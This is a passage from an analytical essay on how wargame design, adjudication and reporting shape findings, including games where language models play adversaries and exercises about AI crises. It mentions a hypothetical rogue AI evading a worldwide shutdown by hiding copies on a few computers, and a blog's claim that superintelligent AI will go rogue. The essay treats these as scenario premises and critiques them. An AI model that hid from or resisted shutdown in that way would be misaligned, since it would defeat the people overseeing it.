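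The underlying model limited what a persona could do. In testing, the small model Mistral 7B often leaned towards diplomatic negotiation even when its persona called for something else, while the larger GPT-3.5 did this less. An organiser who used Mistral 7B to play a hostile state might have concluded that negotiation was promising when the result came from the model's tendency to negotiate. Brennan and colleagues say that clearer prompts could reduce the problem and that larger models often portray personas more faithfully. That may explain why personas mattered in some of their games but had no significant effect in the earlier comparison with experts.

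The players rated the April game 4.25 out of 5 on average, and three-quarters said their assistants had helped them or their team. Perhaps only four of the six players answered the survey, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number and all the figures would fit four respondents. In-Q-Tel built the system and helped to assess it, so these ratings justify further tests but don't reliably measure its value.

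### How a prompt can decide an adversary's behaviour

In November 2025 George Mason University's National Security Institute ran a game in which ChatGPT 4.0, working from a prompt, took the place of a human red team. Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries played their own countries in an Arctic crisis. ChatGPT played Russia, which had anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under military escort. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) explains that the institute wanted to find out whether an ordinary commercial model could make a credible adversary. Human red teams are expensive and hard to scale, and organisers can use only the experts who are available, with whatever biases they have.

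When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coastguard ships, protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. This divided the attachés, some of whom wanted to keep up the pressure while others feared losing the public argument. They recognised the mixture of legal claims, economic pressure and deniable operations from Russia's real conduct.

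Four Russia specialists, who had not played, reviewed the model's behaviour afterwards. They and the attachés found the model too calm and methodical. It made no direct nuclear threats and took none of the sudden, disproportionate steps they associated with the Russian leadership. Wolfe attributes much of this to the prompt, which gave numerical weights to Russian institutions and told the model to weigh its aims against the risk of escalation. The table pairs some of these choices with the behaviour that followed.

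| What the prompt contained | What happened in play |
|---|---|
| A penalty for escalation, averaging the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home | The model kept its pressure below the level of open conflict |
| The largest weight for Putin's regime, but no description of his personal style or appetite for risk | The model acted like a rational bureaucracy and never tried direct contact between leaders |
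| Small adjustments, such as adding 0.1 to the defence ministry's weight after a NATO attack | Pressure rose in steady steps, sometimes with little regard to what NATO did |
| Weights for two intelligence services, but none for military intelligence | The model may have used fewer aggressive, deniable operations than Russia would |
| A request for a short rationale, but not for the alternatives it had rejected | Players and reviewers could not tell why it had chosen a move |

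None of these choices looks like an attempt to obtain a particular answer, and Wolfe lists them as limitations. But a sponsor could use the same settings to steer the result. A larger penalty would produce a more cautious Russia, which would make a firm NATO response look safe. A smaller penalty might produce a reckless Russia and strengthen the case for more forces in the Arctic. A model will usually follow an instruction to play badly, which a human red team could complain about.

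Wolfe also suspects that models trained on a broad range of text tend towards reasoned, consensus-style answers, so the prompt may not be the only reason the model stayed calm. One game with one prompt cannot separate this tendency from the effect of the penalty. The institute could try to separate them by giving the model the same situation without the penalty. If the model still stayed calm, its training would be the more likely cause.

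Wolfe recommends adding features such as sensitivity to humiliation, a leader's tolerance for risk and larger changes in behaviour after particular events. These could make the adversary more realistic, but they would also change what the game can be evidence for. If the designers tell a model to escalate after a humiliation and it does, the escalation reflects their theory of Russia and is not evidence for it. Players can still learn from facing an adversary built on that theory. Expert reviewers can say whether the model behaves like the Russia they know, but this does not fully solve the problem, because a real adversary's next move may surprise them too.

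Human players caught errors that the organisers had let through. The model cited a 1974 convention on safety at sea as the basis for an exclusion zone, and the Latvian attaché objected that the convention does not provide for one. The model also offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland. Later models may make fewer such mistakes, but their better knowledge would not settle which version of Putin the prompt should describe or who should write it.

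### Whether cheap repetition helps

A model can play the same crisis a thousand times, which is impractical for a group of attachés who may be free for only one afternoon. Snow Globe can run entire games without human players. Repetition reduces the effect of chance, which is a serious weakness of most human exercises, but it does not remove any consistent bias.

Suppose that real leaders would escalate in 30% of crises of a certain kind, while a model with a particular prompt escalates in 50%. After n games, the standard error of the model's measured rate, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is:

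√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n)

The standard error of the model's escalation rate is about 16 percentage points after 10 games and 1.6 after 1,000. An organiser who plays 1,000 games will know precisely that the model escalates about half the time, but that rate will still be 20 points too high for real leaders. A thousand answers from one model with one prompt are more like a long interview with one player than a survey of a thousand people.

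Using several models is better than relying on one, because any disagreement between them shows that the choice of model affects the result. Agreement makes the result more reliable, although models trained on much of the same text may share the same mistakes. An organiser could also vary the prompt by removing the penalty for escalation, changing the leader's tolerance for risk or shortening the deadline, and see which changes alter the outcome. Doing this with human teams would take months and many participants.

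Because games with AI players are easy to rerun, it is also easier to pick a convenient result. Suppose an organiser tries 20 prompts, each with a 5% chance of producing a striking result by luck alone. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Sponsors and readers who see only that game may sincerely believe its result. With human players, the cost of each run limits how often an organiser can try again.

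Compton and colleagues object to automation on other grounds, arguing that the main value of a wargame is in what people say to one another when a plan fails, and that no machine can replace this discussion. They work in the Naval War College's wargaming department, so they have a professional interest in games with human players. They accept some uses of AI, such as sorting notes and surveys after a game. Their argument is strongest when the sponsor wants to learn about its own people. For example, a navy that wants to know whether its commanders would question a faulty AI recommendation needs those commanders to play.

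## How rules and umpires decide the outcome

After players choose an action, the organisers must decide whether it works. The same action can succeed under one method of adjudication and fail under another. A sponsor or designer can therefore shape the finding at this stage even if the scenario is fair and the players are well chosen. Discussion exercises such as Robot Insurgency skip this step.

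### Four methods of adjudication

With fixed rules, the designers decide before play what each action will do, often in a table or a computer model. Players can check the ruling, and nobody can change it during play. With dice, the designers set the odds and leave the result to chance.

In a matrix game, a player proposes an action and gives reasons why it would succeed, and other players give reasons why it would fail. The umpire then rules on the arguments or converts them into odds for a dice roll. Gruetzemacher and colleagues use the term a little differently, for games in which a matrix scores actions by the resources behind them. In the freest method, an umpire simply decides what would happen. This method suits AI exercises because players invent actions that no rulebook covers, but it makes the result depend heavily on what the umpire believes about AI.

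| Method | What the organiser controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Which strategies pay off | A mistaken rule produces the same error in every run |
| Dice | The odds of success | One unlucky roll can decide a whole run |
| Argument | Which arguments count, and for how much | Persuasive players do better than their plans deserve |
| Umpire's judgement | The result of each action | Players and readers can rarely check the reasoning |

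Most games mix these methods. Large games often have a white cell, a group whose only job is to adjudicate. This is useful when players might doubt the facilitator's objectivity. Adjudication remains a weak point even in defence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026) reports that American defence leaders admit to "unsound adjudication methods".

### One action under two methods

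Suppose a team playing the American government tries to take over the country's leading AI company, and under a fixed rule the side with more political influence wins. If the government has 6 points of influence and the company has 5, the takeover succeeds every time.

Suppose the same team tries the takeover in a matrix game, where it succeeds on a total of 7 or more from two dice. Each argument the umpire accepts moves that target by one, down if it supports the takeover and up if it opposes it. The government argues that emergency powers allow the takeover. The company replies that the courts would delay it, that Congress is divided and that the best researchers would resign. If the umpire accepts all four arguments, the target rises from 7 to 9. Ten of the 36 possible rolls total 9 or more, so the chance of success is 28%. If the umpire rejects one of the company's arguments, the target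 is 8 and the chance is 42%.

After ten runs, one organiser would report that nationalisation always worked and the other that it usually failed, even if the players had made the same decisions in both sets of runs.

### The attack in Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over adjudication concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, which US Joint Forces Command ran in July and August of that year. Congress had ordered an exercise on the problems American forces would face after 2010. Zenko (2015) reports in *Millennium Challenge* that the exercise took two years to develop, cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members at 17 simulation sites and nine sites with live troops.

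The command organised the exercise and had an interest in its outcome, because it had developed the main concept under test. This concept, rapid decisive operations, was a way to win wars quickly by combining military force with diplomatic, economic and information measures. *Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002) sets out the hypothesis that, with a better headquarters and a fuller analysis of the enemy, American forces of 2007 could carry out such operations against a determined opponent of the same year.

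Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led the blue team of 350 people, which played the American side. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, led a red team of 90 that represented a country resembling Iraq or Iran. In the command's game the year before, controllers had told Van Riper that the Americans had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although the blue commander never knew where they were. The command promised him that this game would be honest. General Buck Kernan, who headed the command and had personally picked Van Riper, said publicly that the red team could win.

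The blue team issued an ultimatum demanding surrender, and Van Riper decided to strike first. To keep the Americans from intercepting his plans, he sent sensitive messages by courier and had airfield towers signal aircraft with lights. His forces then fired missiles from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. The attack overwhelmed the fleet's defences and sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in about ten minutes. Published counts differ, and OODA Loop describes a strike on a fleet of 16.

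Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, records two assessments of the losses from this attack. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare first worked out the losses from the hits in the simulation. He later learned that a modelling fault had stopped the blue team's missiles from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft. He removed all the hits from air-launched missiles and found that only one more ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, would have survived.

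The naval officer had worked out the losses from the missile hits, but the controllers ruled that the blue team had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper writes that the controllers based their figures on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise".

According to Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, an adjudicator held that the attack would not have happened in real warfare. That objection is fair to raise about any surprise move, since a simulation can miss obstacles that would stop it. But if the attack was impossible, the blue team should have lost no ships, so the objection does not justify a loss of four.

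### The limits on the red team

After the attack, the controllers restored most of the fleet. They forbade the red team to fire on the V-22 aircraft and C-130 transports bringing in American troops, and told it to place air defences in the open, where the blue team could destroy them. Van Riper also recorded other restrictions, from before and after the attack, and the reasons the controllers gave.

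| Restriction or instruction | Reason given |
|---|---|
| No significant red attacks between 9 pm and 9 am, except in response to the blue team | Too few staff to run the simulation around the clock |
| No terrorist attack on an aircraft carrying out the American deployment | The computer handling the deployment had too little spare memory to change it |
| No chemical weapons, first request | The attack did not fit the character of the red commander |
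| No chemical weapons, second request | The blue response would need a higher security classification than the exercise had |
| Red forces on two of four disputed islands must surrender | The blue team could not gather enough strength to attack all four |

Some of these reasons are mundane, such as a computer's lack of memory, which is not evidence that anyone meant to favor the blue team. But each restriction made that team's task easier. The night rules changed twice, and under one version red forces would not start combat "but Blue may". The blue team also fired advanced missile interceptors, 67 more than would have existed even if the manufacturer had delivered the first batch a year early. When the blue team could not find the red commander, controllers scripted his location each day until a planned raid killed him.

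One of the controllers' decisions partly helped the red team. Before play began, they moved the American fleet into the Gulf and forbade the red team to lay mines or attack it on the way. Van Riper objected that this removed part of his strategy, but it also left the fleet within reach of his missiles when play started.

Van Riper graded how much each problem would affect an assessment of the concepts, calling the one-sided simulated news coverage minor and the scripting very significant. He also allowed that the forced surrender might have resulted from a failure of the American concept, a design that made his forces too strong, or faults in the model. These distinctions make his critique more convincing than a blanket complaint, but he was not neutral. Zenko describes him as a prominent sceptic of the concepts who set out to show their shortcomings by winning.

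### Van Riper's departure and the official report

On 29 July the exercise director began sending instructions to the red team through its chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. When Van Riper complained, Kernan told him he was playing out of character. Six days into the exercise, Van Riper told his team to follow the chief of staff's orders, then stepped down. He stayed as an adviser for the remaining 17 days, during which the blue team achieved most of its objectives.

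In his critique, dated 12 August, he concluded that the result had been "preordained from at least 31 July" and that the event could be presented only as training. He gave six copies to senior leaders and received no response. An email setting out his concerns reached the *Army Times*, and the dispute became public. The critique stayed secret until the Pentagon released part of it in 2024. The release took eleven years and reviews by five agencies, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024).

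U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* became public about ten years after the exercise. It acknowledges that controllers gradually constrained the red team until "the end state was scripted", which ensured a blue victory. Yet its summary calls the event the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". The exercise may well have involved more real headquarters and troops than any before it, but a scripted victory is not evidence that the concept works.

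Although the command controlled the outcome, its ideas did not win full approval. At a press briefing that September (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002), Kernan said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward. He wanted more work on effects-based operations, the idea of combining all forms of national power to influence an enemy, and on the tools for analysing the enemy. Van Riper, the command's harshest critic, had also seen little sign that either worked.

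Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, write that the command's deputy commander declared the concepts "validated", which prompted Van Riper to speak out. Anderson had played on the red team. He and Dilegge add that the staff responsible for the concepts oversaw the white, red and blue cells and controlled the analysis. The exercise had a separate group of umpires, but those staff could overrule an embarrassing result.

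### When a reset is legitimate

Kernan had practical reasons to restore the fleet. Congress had required live forces as well as simulation, and the paratroopers and marines waiting to practise an assault were available for only 36 hours. With the war in Afghanistan under way, the armed services also needed much of the equipment elsewhere. "I had to do the forcible entry piece," Kernan recalled. At the press briefing, he pointed out that organisers can quickly reset symbols on a screen but not troops in the field.

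This is a good defence of the decision to continue. If the exercise had stopped when the fleet sank, thousands of people would have lost training that was hard to reschedule, and the command would have learned nothing about the landing. A second attempt could also test whether the blue team had learned from the first. Zenko writes that the team applied those lessons and fought off later attacks. But the controllers had meanwhile weakened the red team, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from learning.

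A reset is legitimate if it serves a stated purpose, such as training live troops, and the analysts keep the first result and report every change made before the next attempt. They also have to limit their conclusions to what the later play could test. A landing that starts with a restored fleet can show how troops carry out an assault, but not whether the fleet would survive long enough to deliver them.

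Anderson and Dilegge say that controllers promised to note the earlier results in the analysis but did not. The final report did describe how the red team caught the blue team off guard, though outsiders could not read it for years. Jones reports that the document called the loss of the carrier group only "moderately unsuccessful". Anderson and Dilegge recommend never combining a wargame, an experiment and a live exercise in one event. Separating them would have let the troops practise their landing while the simulated war continued without a fleet, although it might have made the landing less realistic.

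Bell said that his side had learned "a great lesson" from the opening attack, and he estimates that he later set up at least 20 red teams. The attack revealed a weakness worth investigating, though it does not prove that a real enemy would have sunk 19 ships. The blue team's later victory is much less informative because the controllers had arranged it.

### The Japanese wargame before Midway

Writers often compare Millennium Challenge with the wargame that Japanese officers played before the Battle of Midway in June 1942. In the version told in the U.S. Naval Institute's *War Game Raises Questions* (2002), Japan lost several carriers in the game, and the umpires cancelled the losses to avoid offending the officers who had planned the operation. Japan then lost four carriers in the real battle.

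The fuller account comes largely from a post-war book by Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, two Japanese naval aviators. In the game, American bombers based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers, and a dice roll determined that they scored nine hits and sank two carriers. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who presided, reduced this to three hits and one carrier sunk, and later allowed the sunken carrier to return for the next stage. Ugaki was chief of staff of the Combined Fleet, so he was unlikely to have been acting out of timidity or to protect his superiors.

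There is reason to be cautious about this story, because *Shattered Sword*, Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully's history of the battle, showed that Fuchida's account of Midway is unreliable on other important points. Defenders of Ugaki's ruling also note that land-based bombers from Midway hit no Japanese carriers in the real battle, where dive bombers from American carriers did the fatal damage. Ugaki's reduced figure was closer than the dice roll to how the land-based bombers actually performed.

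Even so, the ruling may have deprived the planners of a useful warning. If an enemy could surprise the carriers while they were attacking Midway, it mattered less where the enemy aircraft came from. An umpire can correct an implausible number of hits and still ask the staff to plan for the danger the roll exposed. The story is weak evidence that an honest game would have saved the fleet, but it illustrates how a reasonable correction can end a discussion too soon.

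### How Intelligence Rising works

In Intelligence Rising, the umpires are also the designers. The game began as an unstructured role play in 2017, and its creators developed a structured version at workshops in Oxford in 2019 and 2020. Gruetzemacher and colleagues base their findings on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play.

Players form four teams, usually the United States, China and a large technology company from each country. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among AI projects. It can keep either choice secret. All teams commit to their decisions before the facilitator resolves them together.

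Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which advances make others possible. It has one lane for language and models of the world, and another for AI that learns by acting in increasingly complex environments. Both lead to the top of the tree, which the designers call radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the industrial revolution did. Teams also have scores for budget, "soft" power (influence), "hard" power (military strength) and "cyber" power (the ability to attack or defend computer systems). The facilitator considers these scores when deciding, often with dice, whether actions succeed.

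When a team in an AI wargame deploys the most advanced AI, it normally rolls dice to determine whether the system is safe. Earlier safety research can affect the result a great deal, but chance usually still plays a part.

The game's stated purposes are to explore plausible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from AI. The second is a form of persuasion, and the designers are open about it. Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios in 2025 that he wanted members of the Trump administration to play, partly to help them realise that developing AI responsibly requires coordination. He may be right about coordination, but he already held that view before those officials played.

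### Who played and who judged

Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and James Fox helped create the game, co-wrote the study and between them facilitated all 43 sessions. They acknowledge that their roles allowed them to steer the story, both openly and unintentionally. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated, led the discussion in which they compared their experiences. Facilitators had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence relies on memory.

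All five conference games took place at effective altruism events, where many people already worry about AI risk. Most of the other groups came through word of mouth. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States, six elsewhere in Europe, one in Singapore and eight online. At least 39 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so. These players know the technology and the policy debates, but they may also arrive with similar ideas about how an AI race would unfold.

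The players' backgrounds affect some findings more than others. Facilitators reported that China behaved relatively rationally and took safety seriously, and that agreements often collapsed after a Republican replaced a Democrat as American president. They also noticed that their mostly Western players felt less comfortable playing Chinese roles, and that even Americans struggled to switch between playing Democratic and Republican presidents. Over the years, the facilitators became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in an AI race if an agreement protected Western autonomy. Their reasons include the damage a war would do, which anyone can assess without the game. But the restraint they saw in China came mainly from Europeans and Americans imagining how Chinese leaders would act.

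### Rules that return as findings

The study reports twelve recurring patterns. Companies raced one another while telling governments that safety mattered. Spying was widespread, and a side that was losing the race often attacked the leader. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time. In around a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led China to seize Taiwan's chip factories, which slowed AI progress but did not stop it.

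Some of these patterns closely follow the rules or the way facilitators applied them.

| Rule or ruling | Reported finding | What the players decided |
|---|---|---|
| An American takeover of an AI company needs extra checks, for example for opposition in Congress or the courts | Nationalisation is easier in China | Whether and when to attempt it |
| The United States holds an election every two turns, decided by dice and current events | Elections disrupt American strategy | How a new president behaves |
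| Problems caused by new AI products reduce global stability until someone deals with them | Slow policymaking makes the world less stable | Which problems to tackle |
| Teams usually roll dice for the safety of the most advanced AI | Humanity's survival often depends on chance | How much safety research to do first |

The extra checks on nationalisation work much like the arguments in the matrix example. Suppose, for illustration, that each check has a 50% chance of success, and that a takeover needs one check in China and three in the United States. The Chinese takeover would succeed 50% of the time and the American one 12.5%, a fourfold difference even if both governments tried equally hard. American presidents face stronger courts and legislatures than Chinese leaders do, so the finding is probably correct. But the evidence for it comes from the knowledge of the two political systems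 that the designers used to write the rule, and running more games would add little.

The three facilitators also resolved some important actions differently. Each made their own decisions about nationalisation and about how safe an advanced AI was, then shared lessons with the others. Sharing made their rulings more consistent, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among umpires who had never conferred.

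Facilitators' growing fear of war can come partly from their own rulings. Suppose a facilitator expects a losing government to attack and therefore rules that tensions rise quickly whenever one side falls behind. Players see the danger and attack first. After several games, the facilitator has watched many AI races end in war and feels more certain, although his rulings helped cause those wars. The fear could still be justified, since a government that expects permanent defeat has a strong motive to act. To learn how much facilitators affect the outcome, an organiser could give the same recorded moves to facilitators with different views and compare their rulings.

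Other observations depend less on the rules. Players representing China and its technology company often sat together and planned as one team, although nobody told them to. No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Many of these players cared about AI safety, so their prior opinions do not easily explain the result. The victory conditions might explain it, because they gave teams a reason to deploy, and players faced no real consequences. Real companies also have incentives to deploy first, but a disaster would harm their executives too.

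The game's designers concentrated on large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft and treated start-ups as outside shocks, though they acknowledge in the study that small firms were producing many of the most innovative systems. If start-ups had had their own teams, the game might have produced different alliances or less government control.

### Speeding up AI to change players' minds

The designers made AI advance faster in the game than in their own median forecast. They wanted players to conclude that AI might develop faster than they had expected, not that the game's timetable was accurate. In 2024, the designers judged that the faster rate had been closer to reality than their median forecast.

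The influence here is clear, and it seems to have moved people towards the truth. The designers evaluated their own work, but outside evidence supports their conclusion. They cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which both experts and professional forecasters underestimated progress on AI tests. British government figures also show that the length of software tasks AI can complete has increased very rapidly since then.

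Bayes' rule shows why the game's speed was nevertheless no evidence for the speed of AI. Let "fast world" mean that real progress will be fast and "slow world" that it will not:

odds of a fast world after playing = odds before playing × P(fast game | fast world) ÷ P(fast game | slow world)

The designers chose a fast game without knowing which world they were in, so the game would have been fast in either one. Both probabilities are therefore 1, and the odds should stay the same. A player could still reasonably revise a forecast if the game drew attention to a possibility they had ignored, or if other players offered good arguments.

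The game's designers exaggerated its timetable to raise alarm, but anyone who dismissed it for that reason would have misjudged the pace of AI. Players who accepted the timetable ended up better prepared than they would have been with the designers' honest median forecast. They were lucky, because if AI progress had stalled in 2021, the same game would have pushed them further from the truth.

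## How play is turned into published findings

After a run ends, the only record of what the players said is in notes and memories. At two hours each and 130 words a minute, the four runs of Robot Insurgency could have produced more than 60,000 words of talk, but the findings in RAND's report fill six pages. Someone had to decide what to write down, which remarks belonged together and which mattered most. A sponsor or an organiser can influence the findings through those decisions even if nobody interfered with the play.

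### From talk to notes

RAND based the Day After AGI exercises on an older format developed by its researchers. Each of the 10 to 16 players represents the interests of an office without having to imitate anyone who has held it. A notetaker listens for the issues on which players' judgments depend, the capabilities they want and the playbooks (plans prepared in advance) they would need.

Notetakers also record needs that players only imply, as Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. Interpretation therefore begins during the discussion. In all four runs, players questioned whether the government could order a wide shutdown of connected machines such as robots and vehicles. Smith and colleagues inferred a need to know which machines are in use, to be able to work with the companies involved, and possibly to have shutdown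 switches and manual backups. The inference is reasonable, but a player who asks whether a shutdown is possible may also doubt that it is wise, and a notetaker who writes only "shutdown capability" leaves out that doubt.

Analysts who had watched the runs then reviewed the notes and picked out the judgments they considered most critical to the players' decisions. Observers can remember how strongly people felt about a point, but they also know what the team hoped to learn. Smith and colleagues do not describe any written rules for sorting the remarks or a second analyst who sorted them independently, so it is hard to tell whether another team would have found the same themes in the notes. Even so, notes taken during play are better evidence than the facilitators' memories that supplied much of the material on Intelligence Rising.

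Around the time of the first after-action report, in October 2025, Girven counted 52 runs using this method across nine scenarios and called them a "growing empirical base". RAND now says it has run hundreds of simulations. Its reports on Robot Insurgency and four other scenarios cover 46 runs. Some of the unreported runs may have been teaching sessions, and more reports may follow. But if RAND chose the most interesting scenarios to write up, the published reports would make the series look more productive than it was.

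### A template that calls for a list

The Robot Insurgency report sorts its findings under the same three headings as the notes: issues, capabilities and playbooks. Any discussion of a crisis will produce entries for all three. The report lists seven issues, seven main capabilities and five playbooks, but some entries overlap. Shutting down vulnerable systems, for example, appears as an issue, a capability and a playbook, so the lengths of the lists don't reliably show how many separate ideas the players had.

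The template has no section for capabilities the government already has, proposals that players rejected, or measures whose harms would outweigh their benefits. If a player raised any of these, the analysts would have no obvious place to put them. Players expected emergency measures to have serious social and economic side effects, and asked for estimates. The report presents this as a need for more analysis, but it could equally have been a reason to leave some capabilities off the list.

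Other exercises in the same format also end in lists of preparations. Shamir and colleagues report six priorities from the European exercises, including agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis and better information from developers. The format would produce such a list even for a well-prepared government, so the repeated lists are not evidence that governments are unprepared.

The content of the lists is more informative than their existence, because nothing in the template required players to ask for a private channel to China about rogue AI or for a better understanding of an AI's motives. The scenario encouraged both requests, since its second turn introduces a global threat that does not communicate. But a hawkish group could have refused to work with China, and no group did.

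### What readers can and cannot check

Smith and colleagues help readers by publishing a table of who took part in each run, explaining how they recruited, naming the donors and often stating how many runs a point came up in. They also report disagreements. In the two runs where players discussed messages to the public, some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others warned that this could wreck systems needed to end the crisis.

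These counts make it possible to compare the body of the report with its key takeaways, which are the part most people will read.

| Point raised by players | Runs in which it came up | Place in the key takeaways |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out quickly who was behind the attack | All four | The first takeaway |
| Shutting down threatened systems | All four | Part of the response plan |
| Backups for critical infrastructure | All four | Included |
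| Working with China against a rogue AI | All four | Absent |
| A way to attack the rogue AI | All four | Only a mention of "countermeasures" |
| The public's reaction | Two | Absent |
| Security and civil rights problems with shutdown switches | Two | Absent |
| Secure communications | One | Included |
| Rapid analysis of AI models | Not stated | Listed first among three priorities |

A point can matter even if only one group thinks of it, so the takeaways don't have to reflect how many groups raised each point. But Smith and colleagues write that three capabilities "emerged as priorities for participants" without describing a vote or ranking. The analysts may have decided themselves which ones mattered most.

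The phrase "in all exercises" also gives little information about how many people agreed. If at least two players in each run supported a point, the total could be from eight to 50.

Readers also cannot see the courses of action that fictional staff presented to the players. According to the scenario summary, the government is already considering military options and a shutdown of digital systems in turn one. If the briefing offered a shutdown as an option, it is less surprising that every group discussed one. To sharpen the discussion, the team also made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs, but it does not list these changes. Improving an exercise between runs is sensible, but later groups may have agreed with earlier ones partly because the team revised the options in response to the earlier discussions.

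The team says it chose to "lean into" the loss of control. Turn two is therefore weak evidence of which AI crisis the players would have considered most urgent.

Two RAND colleagues reviewed the report. Colleagues who know the method can catch mistakes that an outsider would miss, and RAND has a formal quality process. But the reviewers share an employer with the people who wrote the scenario, ran the exercise and analysed the notes, and with some of the players. The table of participants lists RAND and outside analysts in the same rows, so it doesn't show how many of the 33 analysts were judging a crisis that their own colleagues had written.

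### Pooling groups that differed

A report that combines several runs usually attributes its findings to "participants", as though one large group had met. The four Robot Insurgency groups, for example, were very different from one another.

| Run | Current or former officials | Senior analysts | Junior analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

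Eleven of the 17 officials played in the fourth run, which had no analysts. Suppose that 30 of the 39 players in the first three runs supported a measure, but only three of the 11 in the fourth did. The pooled result would be 33 out of 50, or 66% in favour. Most readers would take that as approval from the kind of people who sit on the National Security Council, even though eight of the 11 players in the only all-official run did not support it.

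The runs may also have differed in procedure. In some Day After AGI sessions, the facilitator asks players to backcast, or work out what someone could have done earlier to prevent the crisis. In two runs, players who backcast about installing shutdown switches raised concerns about security and civil rights. Smith and colleagues do not say whether the other two groups also backcast. If they did not, their silence is weak evidence that they had no objections, because people in the middle of an emergency have little reason to discuss how a switch might be misused in ordinary times.

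Pooling results is still useful when groups agree despite their differences. All four groups wanted faster attribution, including the group of officials and the group of mostly junior analysts, so the mix of players is unlikely to explain the agreement.

### One run treated as a result

A single run makes a vivid story, and people who were there tend to retell it as if it were a real event. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a blog post, opens with an exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*. The players shut down AI around the world after it went conspicuously rogue, but this took months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. "We lost," the author writes, then argues that some individual superintelligent AI is "basically guaranteed" to go rogue unless people change course or something else kills them first.

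By the author's own account, the players assessed their position at the end of the game and "largely agreed" that the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone. The defeat was most players' opinion rather than an outcome of the game, since no one played out the months in which the AI would have had to find computing power, money and allies while the world searched for it. The exercise also began from a forecast in which such systems exist, so it could not support a prediction that one will go rogue.

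The author rests only part of the argument on the game, and also considers whether other AIs might have stopped the rogue one if the players had not switched them off. The conclusion could be right, since an AI much better than people at hacking and persuasion might well recover from a few surviving copies. But that depends on how well such a system could work in hiding, which players can only guess but computer security researchers can study.

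### A remark becomes a recommendation

Players make many remarks in a two-hour game, some only to fill a silence or annoy a colleague. When an analyst files one of these remarks under "capabilities", it looks like considered advice.

The Robot Insurgency report attributes the request for secure communications to players in one run, who pointed out that the rogue AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks. The key takeaways say that "many participants" indicated that the country would need secure communications and backup systems. Both statements can be true if many people in that one group agreed, or if "many" refers mainly to the backups. But a reader of the takeaways would probably assume that the idea came up throughout the series. The idea is still good, and a communications engineer could assess it without knowing how many players had mentioned it.

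Other remarks are harder to use as evidence. When asked how to fight the rogue AI, players brainstormed options ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. Smith and colleagues present these as ideas from a discussion and describe the capabilities only as potential areas for research and investment. Anyone quoting them should keep that qualification. If an advocate later wrote that a RAND exercise had identified a need for such weapons, the claim would have some basis in the report, but nobody had compared the weapons' likely effect on the AI with the damage to hospitals and power stations.

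### Conditions that disappear

A scenario's premises are among the easiest details to cut when someone shortens a report. The web summary by Smith and colleagues keeps the condition that a rogue AI caused the almost unstoppable attack, but leaves out the table of participants, the changes between runs and the decision to emphasise loss of control. Someone who reads only that page learns that a simulated Principals Committee met, but not that two-thirds of the people playing its members were analysts.

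The choice of tense can also hide the conditions behind a finding. In the summary of the European exercises, Shamir and colleagues write that national agencies "lacked a baseline assessment" of how exposed infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks. Quoted alone, this reads as a discovery about Germany, France and the Netherlands, but it could also describe the fictional agencies in the exercise or the players' opinion of their real ones. An audit of each country's agencies could establish whether they lacked such an assessment.

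A headline can then omit any remaining conditions on a finding. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players considered biological surveillance and early warning the most important capability to develop after they worked through a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus created with AI. The headline "Experts put disease surveillance first" would be accurate but incomplete, and most people would take it as a ranking of all the things a government could do about AI. The finding depends on the scenario, and players who had faced a cyberattack would have had little reason to mention disease. Axios similarly left out the conditions when it claimed that Intelligence Rising had validated growing alarm.

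### The Sigma games and an unwelcome answer

The Pentagon's Sigma games on Vietnam are a rare case in which later documents show what happened to a finding that powerful people disliked. The first game of 1964 took place from 6 to 9 April, after President Johnson ordered planning for military pressure on North Vietnam. According to the archive entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*, three teams of about 15 people made two moves, and umpires decided the results at their own discretion.

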